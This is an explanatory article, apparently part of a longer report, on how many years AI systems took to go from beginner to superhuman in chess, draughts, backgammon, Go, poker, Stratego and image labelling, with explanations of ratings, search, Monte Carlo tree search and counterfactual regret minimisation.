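# Why the time AI takes to go from amateur to superhuman differs so much between domains

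## What does it mean for AI to cross the human range?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now outperforms the best people at many tasks, but the time it took to get there from a beginner's level varies greatly. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, puts the time for chess programs at about 49 years. Programs that label photographs took about three years to go from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures that has been a standard test for such programs since 2010.

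The time AI takes to cross the human range matters because some abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a pathogen, become dangerous within that range or just above it. If the crossing takes decades, governments and developers have time to notice and prepare, but a three-year crossing could be half over before anyone has tested a system and published the result.

### Bands, stretches and spans

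The human range is the range of performance at a task from a beginner to the best living human. It can be divided into four levels, which are beginner, amateur, expert and best human. These levels are unusually clear in chess because players have numerical ratings. A beginner is rated around 800, an average tournament player about 1500 and a professional 2200 or more, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. For most other tasks nobody has defined the levels, so anyone who wants to date AI's progress through them has to define them first.

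AI Impacts divides the history of each task into three periods: from the first attempt to beginner level, from beginner to superhuman level, and any progress after that. Its *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) shows them most clearly. The first draughts program ran in 1951, and a program probably played at beginner level by about 1956. About 38 years later, in 1994, the program Chinook took the world title. Progress continued until 2007, when researchers established that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

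A span is the number of years between when AI first reaches a stated lower level, beginner or amateur, and when it becomes superhuman. Superhuman means reliably better than the best human under stated conditions, which is stricter than winning one match. Several published spans end at a lower standard. The ImageNet span ends in 2015, when a program's error rate of 4.5% fell below the 5.1% of one person, the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred pictures. No one knows how well a gifted person would do after years of training, because hardly anyone takes up ImageNet labelling.

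StarCraft, a real-time strategy video game, has the same problem. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, counts about 21 years from beginner level to a 2018 victory over a professional who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship standings. His table labels this period "beginner to superhuman", but on the evidence of a win over the 13th-best player, AI had entered the human range and not yet passed the top of it.

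### How ratings measure strength

The chess figures depend on the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength that the physics professor and chess master Arpad Elo devised. The difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For player A with rating Ra against player B with rating Rb:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

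Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1, the power of ten is 0.1, and A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%. In July 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, which is 676 points above the human record of 2882. For a game between the program and a human with that record rating, the exponent is −1.69 and the program's expected score is about 98%. The human would score about two points in a hundred games, perhaps from four draws and no wins.

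The formula only holds among players who have played one another or share opponents, and engines mostly play engines. The machine ratings in the chess record come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which ran programs against each other on standard hardware and occasionally adjusted the whole list to fit results against people. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* records seven such adjustments between 1985 and 2000, all downward. In 2000 the association took 100 points off every program because the top of the list looked too high compared with human ratings. A comparison between the best engine and the best human is therefore uncertain by at least some tens of points, which is several years of progress at the top of chess.

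Where people do not compete head to head, researchers usually rank a machine by percentile, the share of a human group that it outperforms, or by how many standard deviations (SDs) it scores above the group's average. The SD measures how spread out the group's scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, one SD above the average is about the 84th percentile and two SDs about the 98th. Both measures depend on which group is chosen. A chess player rated 1500 is ordinary among American tournament players but very strong compared with the general population, most of whom have never studied the game.

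### How measurement choices change a span

How long AI takes to cross the human range depends partly on how beginner and superhuman performance are defined. For ImageNet, AI Impacts had five people, its own researchers and some friends, try the task without a time limit. With five guesses allowed per picture, they got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, reached about 85%, which beat the median but not the best of the five. A later compilation, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, sets the beginner's error rate at roughly twice that of a trained annotator, which moves the start of the crossing from 2012 to 2013. It also treats that annotator as an average human and requires half the annotator's error rate for superhuman performance, which moves the end from 2015 to 2017. The crossing then takes four years instead of three, and the 2015 programs that AI Impacts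 counts as superhuman are classed as average.

For some tasks, there is no record of when AI reached beginner level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* could not date this for poker, because researchers tested their programs almost exclusively against professionals and other programs. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson found that the earliest system for detecting this eye disease in photographs, from 1996, performed only a little worse than eye specialists.

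The end of a span is equally debatable. In 1997 Deep Blue, a specialised IBM chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. That score corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points, but if one of Deep Blue's wins had gone to Kasparov, he would have won the match by the same margin. Deep Blue played too few games to earn a dependable rating. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, an online analysis of how engines perform on older computers, plots it at 2900 but calls the choice "a bit arbitrarily set". AI Impacts therefore ends the chess span in 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list and passed Kasparov's highest rating, 2851. That lead is no larger than the one in the match, and by the formula it gives an expected score of only 57%, but it rests on far more games.

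Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, infers from two sets of games that AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, was stronger than the top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, by October 2017. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie over three games in May 2017, but that match alone is weak evidence of who was stronger in general. In October, DeepMind presented a version that had trained by playing against copies of itself (self-play), and it beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that if the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half. An 89% score corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points, so the conclusion fails only if Ke Jie was at least that much stronger than the program that had just beaten him. The argument assumes, as Elo ratings do, that strength against an older program carries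 over to human opponents, which may not hold exactly.

The comparison also depends on the conditions under which the machine plays. In StarCraft a player must issue commands quickly as well as plan, and Korzekwa notes that the AI compares less well if it may not act faster than a human can. He excludes the game's built-in computer opponent because it can always see what the other player is doing. Hardware matters too. Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine, whereas the Swedish list covered programs on ordinary computers, so part of the gap between 1997 and 2006 is the time it took for a desktop machine to do what a supercomputer had done. Conditions also change for human players. AI Impacts suspects that the record rating of 2882, which Magnus Carlsen set in 2014, would be lower if top players had not been able to learn from engines.

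For chess, a few defensible combinations of these choices give the following spans. The later starting date comes from Mac Hack VI, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology program rated 1529 at the end of 1968, about the average for American tournament players.

| Start of the span | End of the span | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner, rating 800 (1957) | Rybka passes the highest human rating (2006) | 49 |
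| Beginner, rating 800 (1957) | The same crossover without the 100-point cut of 2000 (2002) | 45 |
| Beginner, rating 800 (1957) | Deep Blue beats Kasparov (1997) | 40 |
| Average tournament player (1968) | Rybka passes the highest human rating (2006) | 38 |
| Average tournament player (1968) | Deep Blue beats Kasparov (1997) | 29 |

The longest and shortest figures differ by twenty years, even though there is no disagreement about what any program did. Still, 29 years is much longer than the three or four years for ImageNet, and no reasonable choice of endpoints closes that gap.

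Progress can be measured in rating points as well as years. The leading chess program gained about 2,100 points between 1957 and 2006, or 43 a year, and another 656 by July 2020, or 47 a year. Progress therefore continued at much the same pace after programs passed the best human. But rating points do not measure effort evenly either. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports an experiment that gave the engine Stockfish 8 less and less computing time per move. Halving the time lowered its rating by 14 points at the top of the tested range and by 335 points at the bottom.

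Computing power is another scale for measuring the crossing, and perhaps the most important one for comparing domains. In *ROBOT* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that chess machines crossed the human range with the help of a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore, or about 23 doublings over four decades. If researchers in another field could get the same 23 doublings in ten years, AI might cross the human range there in ten years, even if the task were no easier.

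Better software complicates the count because it gets more out of the same machine. Stockfish 8, from 2016, plays at Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer, while the engines of that period needed home computers from about 2006. The usual way to account for this is to measure effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted upward for better algorithms. The chess figures concern computing during play instead of training, but the same principle applies. A span in effective compute combines the gains from computing power and from algorithms, which a span in years doesn't separate.

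### Who compiled the record

AI Impacts began collecting these dates in 2015 to test the idea that AI would pass through the human range very fast. Some people had inferred this from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that all humans, from the village idiot to Einstein, occupy a narrow band on the scale of possible intelligence because their brains are so alike. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gave five cases as evidence against this inference, including chess, Go and draughts, and found that crossing the range typically took on the order of decades. AI Impacts acknowledged that most of its examples, and the ones it knew best, were board games, which might not be typical.

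Most of the detailed work was done between 2018 and 2020, chiefly by Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa, and AI Impacts (2020) published five of the case studies that October. AI Impacts' index of the series, *Range of human performance*, was still a stub in October 2022. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* came later and added poker, text summarisation, visual art and manual dexterity. It was an independent project, but it took its question from AI Impacts and Korzekwa advised on it, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated projects would be.

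The early evidence is thin, as its compilers acknowledge. The beginner date for chess comes from a graph by Moravec that gives no source for its points. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, seven years before the first complete chess program. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's graph, partly because it wanted to err towards a narrow human range. For draughts, AI Impacts relied mostly on Wikipedia, where it found contradictions. It inferred beginner-level play in part from a report that a demonstration to IBM's shareholders had raised the share price. The early Go ratings are informed guesses, one set by a Go programmer, because the programs of the time seldom entered human tournaments. Korzekwa's date for the first competent StarCraft programs is based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs.

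The sources also contain arithmetic errors. Johnson gives "about ten years" for a development that she dates from 1996 to 2016, and the chess page gives the period of progress beyond the human level as 11 years in its summary and at least 14 in its text. The end dates are mostly more reliable than the start dates because they come from public matches and published test results. A five-year error in the start date would change the chess span by a tenth, while a one-year error would change the ImageNet span by a third.

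## How long did AI take to master classic board games?

Chess, draughts, backgammon and Go have some of the longest dated records of progress in AI. Programs took between about 15 and 50 years to go from beginner level to the level of the best human. Chess programs improved fairly steadily throughout, while Go programs spent about two decades among the weaker amateurs and then overtook every professional in the next eleven years.

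### Chess

A chess program chooses its move by looking ahead. It lists its legal moves, usually 30 to 40, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on, forming a game tree. With 35 moves available each time, looking four turns ahead (two by each player) produces about 1.5 million positions, and six turns produces 1.8 billion. No computer can follow every line to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by adding up features such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the kings. It then works backwards from these scores, choosing the move with the highest score on its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the move with the lowest.

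Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has found one move that keeps the game level and is now examining another. If it finds a reply that wins the opponent a rook, it can reject the second move without looking at any other replies. This shortcut is called alpha-beta search. Grace's survey *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) cites an estimate that a chess program has to run about six times faster to look one turn further ahead. Without the shortcut, it would have to run about 35 times faster. For decades, engineers therefore made chess programs stronger largely by running them on faster machines.

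The first complete chess program, from 1957, is probably the one rated about 800 in Moravec's unsourced graph. Mac Hack VI, which reached a rating of 1529 in 1968, was better than most casual players, according to *Computer Chess and Search*. It kept a table of positions it had already evaluated, so it didn't have to evaluate them again when a different order of moves led to them. By about 1980 the best programs were rated around 2000, the level of a strong club player. Soon afterwards Belle, a machine with purpose-built circuits, became the first to earn the title of US master.

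Deep Blue also used special chess hardware. An earlier machine by its designers lost both games of an exhibition match against Kasparov in 1989. They improved its successor to a rating of nearly 2600 by 1995, but in 1996 Deep Blue still lost to Kasparov 4–2, after winning the first game. For the 1997 rematch it had 30 general-purpose processors, each of which could send positions to up to 16 chess chips. Each chip could generate moves, and could search and evaluate more than two million positions a second. The whole machine managed about 200 million. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), also credit search extensions, which follow critical lines further than others, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

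Chess programs improved gradually. Their ratings rose about 730 points between 1957 and 1968, or 66 a year, though the 1957 rating is doubtful. If Deep Blue was roughly Kasparov's equal in 1997, programs took 17 years to gain the 850 points that separate a strong club player from the world champion, or 50 points a year. Grace's survey also finds about 50 points a year for ordinary computers on the Swedish list from 1985 to 2007. Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* puts an expert at 2300. At 50 points a year, the best machines would have reached that level around 1986 and needed another 11 years to reach world champion level. Ordinary computers reached world champion level with Rybka in 2006.

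AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable jump in the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. It came in 2008 and equaled about four years of normal progress. Rybka had already passed Kasparov's best rating by then, and part of the jump came from faster computers that the Swedish association introduced at the same time. The doubts about comparing engine and human ratings affect the 2006 crossing date more than the finding that engines improved steadily.

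### Draughts

English draughts, or checkers, suits tree search even better than chess does, since a player typically has only 8 to 10 moves to choose from. The British programmer Christopher Strachey ran the first draughts program in July 1951. Arthur Samuel of IBM began his own soon afterwards, and by 1956 it could easily beat novices. Samuel cared more about making the program learn than about making it win, and had it adjust its evaluation function from experience.

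In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. According to a history of draughts quoted by AI Impacts, Nealey didn't win the state title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won it. The result shows, at most, that the program could beat a good local player once, but many people concluded that computers had mastered draughts.

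In the late 1970s, a team at Duke University wrote a program that beat Samuel's checkers program in a short match. The team believed it was among the ten best players in the world. The world champion, Marion Tinsley, disagreed, saying that such programs considered many moves but saw very little. Attempts to arrange a match between Tinsley and the program failed, and the team retired it.

Serious work resumed in 1989, when a group at the University of Alberta led by Jonathan Schaeffer started Chinook, which combined alpha-beta search with a database of endgames. The group built the database by working backwards from the simplest positions, where the rules decide the winner. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and otherwise a draw. The group covered all 444 billion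 positions with eight pieces or fewer and compressed the results into six gigabytes.

Whenever Chinook's search reached a position in its database, it used the exact result instead of the evaluation function's estimate. In 1994 the program looked at least 19 turns ahead, and even on the first move, some of the lines it searched reached the database. In many games, before either side had made ten moves, Chinook could establish that it had at least a draw, so its human opponent could no longer win.

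Chinook earned the right to challenge for the world championship in 1990, a year after the project began. The draughts federations refused to approve the match, and a separate title for contests between people and machines was created instead. Tinsley won the first match for that title in 1992, with four wins to Chinook's two in 40 games. The first six games of the 1994 rematch were draws, and Tinsley then withdrew because of ill health. He was diagnosed with cancer the following week and died eight months later.

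Chinook therefore took the title without winning a game in that match. Tinsley was also far better than any other human player, so later victories over his successors don't show whether the 1994 program was stronger than him. When Chinook retired in 1997, it was rated about 200 points above the highest-rated living player, which corresponds to an expected score of 76%. On the strict definition of superhuman, 1997 is a safer date than 1994, which makes the span 41 years instead of 38.

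Draughts probably took 38 years partly because few people worked on it, as well as because it was difficult. Most of the progress that can be dated at the top of the range came in the last five years. Between the Nealey game and 1989 there was little work besides the Duke program, and Samuel's apparent success may have discouraged people from working on the game.

### Backgammon

Dice make it hard to look far ahead in backgammon. A throw of two dice has 21 possible results, and a player can use each in about 20 ways, so every turn multiplies the number of positions by about 400. Programs had to rely on evaluating the current position.

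Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University began work on the backgammon program BKG in 1974. *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (Berliner, 1980) explains that his main difficulty was with evaluation functions that changed abruptly between phases of the game. If a formula treats a position as a middle game until one more piece leaves the board, the program may make a bad move to stay on the side of the boundary where its score looks better. Berliner made the weights of different features change gradually instead. The new version won about 62% of the points against the old one, a very large margin in a game with so much luck.

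An older version of Hans Berliner's backgammon program, BKG, had lost its first two matches at its university's championship in the spring of 1978. In July 1979 a new version beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in an exhibition match. This was the first time a program had defeated the reigning world champion of a recognised game of skill, but the match lasted only five games and BKG had the better dice. Berliner's analysis found that Villa was the better player. He estimated that a good intermediate player would win a match of this length against a world-class opponent about a third of the time.

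The next improvement came from neural networks, mathematical functions whose many adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on examples. In 1987, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained networks on positions that a human expert had evaluated, and the networks reached an intermediate to advanced level (*A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*). Gerald Tesauro's later program Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game programs. Both methods depended on human judgement of which positions were good.

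TD-Gammon, which Tesauro developed at IBM, learned from games against itself. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes the procedure. The network takes a board position as input and estimates the chances of each possible outcome. On every turn it rates the positions that the legal moves would produce, and plays the best one for the side whose turn it is. After each move, the training procedure compares the new estimate with the previous one and changes the weights by

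Δw = α × (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over moves k = 1 to t

Here Y(t) is the network's estimate at move t, and α is a small number that sets the size of the correction. The term ∇Y(k) gives the direction to change each weight to raise the estimate at move k. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 60% to 70% after a move, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and the correction raises it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the correction also applies to moves further back. At the end of the game the actual result replaces Y(t+1), so over many games information about the winner spreads back to the opening.

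The network started with random weights, so its first moves were random and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of turns. Within a few thousand games it had learned simple rules, such as not leaving single pieces exposed, which were enough to play better than a typical human beginner. After 200,000 games, a version given only the positions of the pieces played as well as Neurogammon. TD-Gammon 1.0 added the features Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon and surpassed all earlier programs.

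Bill Robertie, a former backgammon world champion, estimated how many points per game various programs would lose against world-class players: 0.66 for the best earlier commercial program, 0.3 to 0.4 for BKG, and 0.2 to 0.25 for TD-Gammon 1.0, which played in 1991. By 1993, version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans. Programs therefore improved by about an eighth of a point in the twelve years from BKG to the first TD-Gammon, and by about a fifth of a point in the next two years. Much of the second gain came from longer training and from searching slightly further ahead.

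The matches fit Robertie's estimates but are too short to prove them. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost a single point over 40 games against Robertie. In 1998 a later version lost by 8 points over 100 games to Malcolm Davis, then world champion. After analysing the games, Davis and Tesauro both thought the program might have played at a superhuman level apart from one bad mistake in doubling the stakes. Top players had by then adopted some of its opening moves. The program was clearly as good as the best humans in the 1990s, but these results don't show in which year it became reliably better.

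Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, gives about two decades for backgammon, compared with four for chess. The backgammon figure is reasonable as a round number, but the start date is uncertain because there is no clear record of when a program first played like a human beginner. That probably happened between 1974, when Berliner began, and 1978, when BKG was entering human tournaments and losing. From then, it took 15 to 19 years to reach TD-Gammon's near-draw with Robertie in 1993, and 20 to 24 years to reach the Davis match.

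### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, trying to surround territory. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for absolute beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan for stronger players. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan.

The methods that worked for chess failed in Go. The first player has 361 points to choose from, which rules out a deep search of every line. A good evaluation function is also hard to write, because all stones are alike and their value depends on patterns across the board. Programmers relied on large collections of hand-written knowledge, but a weakness in any part could lose the game.

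Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 as part of his doctoral work. Grace's timeline has programs playing better than beginners by 1987, although that date rests on informed guesses. Around 2000 the best programs were claimed to play at 3 kyu, but most experts thought they were closer to 8 kyu, and specialists expected world-class play to take many more decades. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) puts programs generally below 6 kyu as late as 2006. By then they had spent at least 19 years between beginner and middling amateur.

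Monte Carlo tree search, which arrived in 2006, removed the need for an evaluation function. To judge a position, the program finishes the game from there with random or partly random moves and notes who wins. A single game of this kind, called a playout, is worth very little, but over thousands of playouts the side with the better position tends to win more often. The program combines playouts with a game tree by repeating four steps:

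1. It follows promising moves down the tree until it comes to a position that it has not tried.
2. It adds this position to the tree.
3. It plays the game out from there to the end.
4. It updates the record of wins for every position it passed through on the way.

The first step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the program has hardly examined. A common rule is to choose the move with the highest value of

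w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of playouts that began with the move, w is how many of them were wins, N is the total number of playouts from the position, and c is a constant. Say that move A has won 60 playouts out of 100 and move B has won 5 out of 10, with c set to 1. A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries B next. If B keeps losing, its score soon falls below A's. As *Beyond Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2017) explains, the estimates of the best moves improve as the tree grows. The search goes deep where the moves look good, and the program spends little time on the rest.

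The effect on Go was large and quick. Programs reached amateur dan strength by about 2010, according to *FML-based Dynamic Assessment Agent for Human-Machine Cooperative System on Game of Go* (2017), and could compete with professionals on a small 9 by 9 board. Grace's 2013 survey found that one leading program, Zen, improved by close to one dan a year on a public Go server. But *Learning to Play* reports that, despite much effort, performance then hardly improved beyond 4 or 5 dan, and researchers began to suspect that the full-sized board was too large for the method. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* puts programs at roughly 6 dan in 2015. By either estimate, they were strong amateurs but well short of the top professionals.

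AlphaGo got past this barrier by adding two neural networks to the tree search. The policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved through self-play. It directed the search towards a few plausible moves instead of hundreds. The value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position, which gave Go programs the good evaluation function that programmers had never managed to write by hand. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the results of playouts.

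In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) notes that this was the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won the most world titles of the previous decade, 4–1. Its wins against Ke Jie came in May 2017, and a stronger version trained by self-play followed in October.

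Go programs needed at least 19 years to get from beginner to about 6 kyu, about four more to reach the amateur dan ranks, and about seven more to reach the top. They crossed the whole professional range in two years at most. Anyone extrapolating in 2005 from the previous two decades would have expected programs to take much longer to reach the top.

### The four games compared

The games differ more in the time AI took to go from strong amateur to superhuman than in their full spans. Strong amateur means a rating of about 2000 in chess and the first amateur dan ranks in Go. The nearest equivalent in backgammon is BKG in 1979, which Robertie judged a very strong intermediate or weak advanced player. Draughts has no clear date for reaching this level. The earliest candidate is the Nealey game in 1962, but the Duke program of the late 1970s is more convincing.

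Go programs took a relatively long time to go from amateur to superhuman, but they covered the final stretch faster than programs for the other games. Chess programs were slow both overall and in the final stretch. Slow progress through the lower levels is therefore a poor predictor of how long the upper levels will take, especially when a new method appears partway.

| Game | Beginner level | Superhuman, or nearest dated result | Span (years) | From strong amateur (years) |
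|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006, Rybka passes Kasparov's best rating | 49 | About 26 (17 to Deep Blue) |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994, Chinook takes the title | 38 | About 15 to 32 |
| Backgammon | Between 1974 and 1978 | 1993, TD-Gammon nearly level with the best | 15 to 19 | 14 |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017, AlphaGo | More than 30 | About 7 |

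## How long did games with hidden information or real-time play take?

In chess, draughts, backgammon and Go, both players see the whole position. Poker players can't see each other's cards, and in the video games StarCraft and Dota 2, opponents are often out of sight and players act simultaneously. Programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman at two-player poker, and at least 18 years at the board game Stratego. Programs have beaten leading professionals at StarCraft and Dota 2, but the evidence that they became better than the best humans is weaker.

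### Why hidden information defeats ordinary tree search

A chess program can work backwards from the end of its search because a position's value doesn't depend on how the players reached it. In poker, the value of a move also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. Suppose a player bets with a weak hand, hoping her opponent will fold. He probably will if she usually makes this bet with strong hands, but if she often makes it with weak ones, he will call and she will lose more. A program therefore can't work out what the bet is worth by examining only the hand she holds.

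*Counterfactual Regret Minimisation* (Strass, 2026) gives a small game with the same property. Chance picks X or Y, and only the second player sees which. The first player secretly chooses left or right, and the second player then replies. The second player's best reply after X depends on her plan for Y, because that plan affects whether the first player prefers left or right. A program therefore has to solve the two branches together, whereas in chess it could solve each branch separately.

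An information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart. The player has to use the same strategy at every position in the set, and usually has to choose moves at random in certain proportions, because opponents can exploit a predictable player. The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often will at least break even on average, whatever the opponent does.

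### How counterfactual regret minimisation works

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) approaches an equilibrium through self-play. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced it in 2007. It builds on a simpler procedure, regret matching. The regret for an option is how much better the player would have done by choosing it than by following the current strategy. After each round the algorithm adds the new regret to a running total R:

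R(a) ← R(a) + (value of option a − value of the current strategy)

In the next round it chooses each option with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it chooses each option with equal probability.

For example, suppose a player facing a bet can either fold or call, and starts by doing each half the time. Against the opponent's initial strategy, folding loses one chip and calling wins one on average, so her strategy is worth 0. The regret is −1 for folding and +1 for calling, so in the second round she always calls. But the opponent is also learning and now bluffs less, so calling loses three chips. Folding would have been two chips better, which raises its total regret from −1 to +1. Calling did no better than her strategy, because she always called, so its total stays at +1. With the totals equal, she again folds and calls equally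 often in the third round.

The strategy may keep swinging like this, but if two players both use regret matching, their average strategies over all rounds converge to an equilibrium (Nebel and Mattmüller, *Game Theory*). *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) states that if neither player's average regret per round exceeds ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by abandoning the average strategy. Total regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the guaranteed error can take four times as many rounds.

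CFR applies regret matching at every information set. It weights the values there by the probability that the deal and the opponent's moves lead to that point. The weighting is called "counterfactual" because it leaves out the player's own probability of getting there. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), leaving it out lets the algorithm keep learning about situations that the player's current strategy rarely reaches.

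*Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) sped the method up with a small change, resetting negative totals to zero after every round. In the example, folding would have a total of 0 after the first round and 2 after the second, so the player would fold two-thirds of the time in the third round instead of half. An option that did badly early on can therefore recover sooner. CFR+ typically needed less than a tenth of the computing time of earlier versions.

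Both versions store numbers for every information set. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that, with compression, researchers have applied them to games with up to 10^14 such sets. That is enough for the simplest form of poker that people play seriously.

### Poker

Most research has been on Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Limit hold'em fixes the size of each bet, while no-limit lets a player bet any amount up to all of their chips. The two-player limit game has about 3 × 10^17 states, and the no-limit game has about 10^164.

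The first serious program was Michael Caro's ORAC, which played both forms. It reportedly beat professional-level opponents in private tests in 1983, but mostly lost to champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* judges that ORAC was better than a first-time player and worse than top professionals, although there is no official record of its performance. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that AI reached beginner level by 1984 at the latest.

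#### Limit hold'em

Loki, a 1997 program from the University of Alberta, played limit hold'em against several opponents at once. It counted how many possible hands were better or worse than its own and estimated its chance of holding the best one. This made it better than an average player, but well short of world class.

In 2002 the University of Alberta produced PsOpti, a poker program that aimed to play an equilibrium strategy. Most people found its style confusing, but the professional Gautam Rao beat it by finding weaknesses that it could not correct. GS1, a 2006 program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to people by an average of only 0.02 bets per hand. Alberta's next program, Polaris, followed in 2007 and used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) on simplified versions of poker. It kept several strategies and chose among them based on how each would have done in the hands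 already played. It narrowly lost to two professionals but beat a team of six, the first statistically significant win by a program over a group of professionals.

In January 2015 Alberta's Cepheus, which used CFR+, essentially solved two-player limit hold'em. Its strategy was so close to equilibrium that no opponent could expect to win a meaningful amount from it. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* therefore counts 18 years from above-average to superhuman play, from Loki to Cepheus. However, Loki played against several opponents at once, while Cepheus played against one. Being unbeatable is also a stricter standard than being better than the best human, and Polaris's results suggest that programs were already close to the best human players by about 2007. Going from above-average to superhuman play could therefore have taken little more than ten years.

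#### No-limit hold'em

No-limit programs reached the top level of play soon after Cepheus. In 2015 Carnegie Mellon's Claudico finished a match against professionals in a statistical tie, although the humans won more chips. It made some very odd bets, including one of $19,000 to win a pot of $700. Its successor, Libratus, beat four professionals by a large margin in 2017 over 120,000 hands, enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. Libratus combined CFR+ with endgame solving, which calculates a more precise strategy for the end of a hand than is possible for the whole game.

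Libratus played against one opponent at a time. With more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees breaking even, because two players can together leave a third worse off. Pluribus, which Carnegie Mellon and Facebook presented in 2019, searched only a few moves ahead and accounted for how opponents might change their strategies. It decisively beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em two years after Libratus won the two-player game, and it needed far less computing power than earlier programs.

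### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights another piece. In Texas hold'em, an opponent can hold only 1,326 pairs of cards, so a program can consider all of them. A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, which rules out the methods that worked for poker.

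People could play Stratego against home computers by 1990, but that doesn't show how well the programs played. By 2007 programs had their own world championship, and one called Probe won it three times between then and 2010. Perolat and colleagues wrote that the programs before theirs were amateur level at best. Maastricht University, which has worked on its own Stratego program, notes that people can often beat such programs easily because the game involves bluffing.

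DeepMind's DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues presented in 2022, learned from self-play without search. Ordinary self-play tends to cycle when information is hidden. For example, one side learns to attack on the left, the other learns to defend there, and the first switches to the right. DeepNash's training procedure penalised departures from a reference strategy, which made play settle. The resulting strategy then became the new reference, and the procedure repeated. In small games this provably leads to an equilibrium.

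DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon in April 2022 and came third in its ranking. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that these results overstate its strength. Most leading players had left Gravon by then, and the opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses in it. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, but later results support their argument. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked people who played it won, so it was at expert level but not superhuman.

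The rival program, Ataraxos, also learned from self-play. Its training made large changes of strategy early on and smaller ones later, which kept it from going in circles. One neural network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos also searches before each move, with the help of a third network that estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are:

1. The third network proposes many plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces.
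2. For each move it is considering, the program plays on from these arrangements for up to 40 turns, choosing the moves for both sides.
3. It averages its estimates of who is winning in the positions it reaches.
4. It raises the probability of the moves that did well, while staying close to its original strategy, and picks a move at random from the result.

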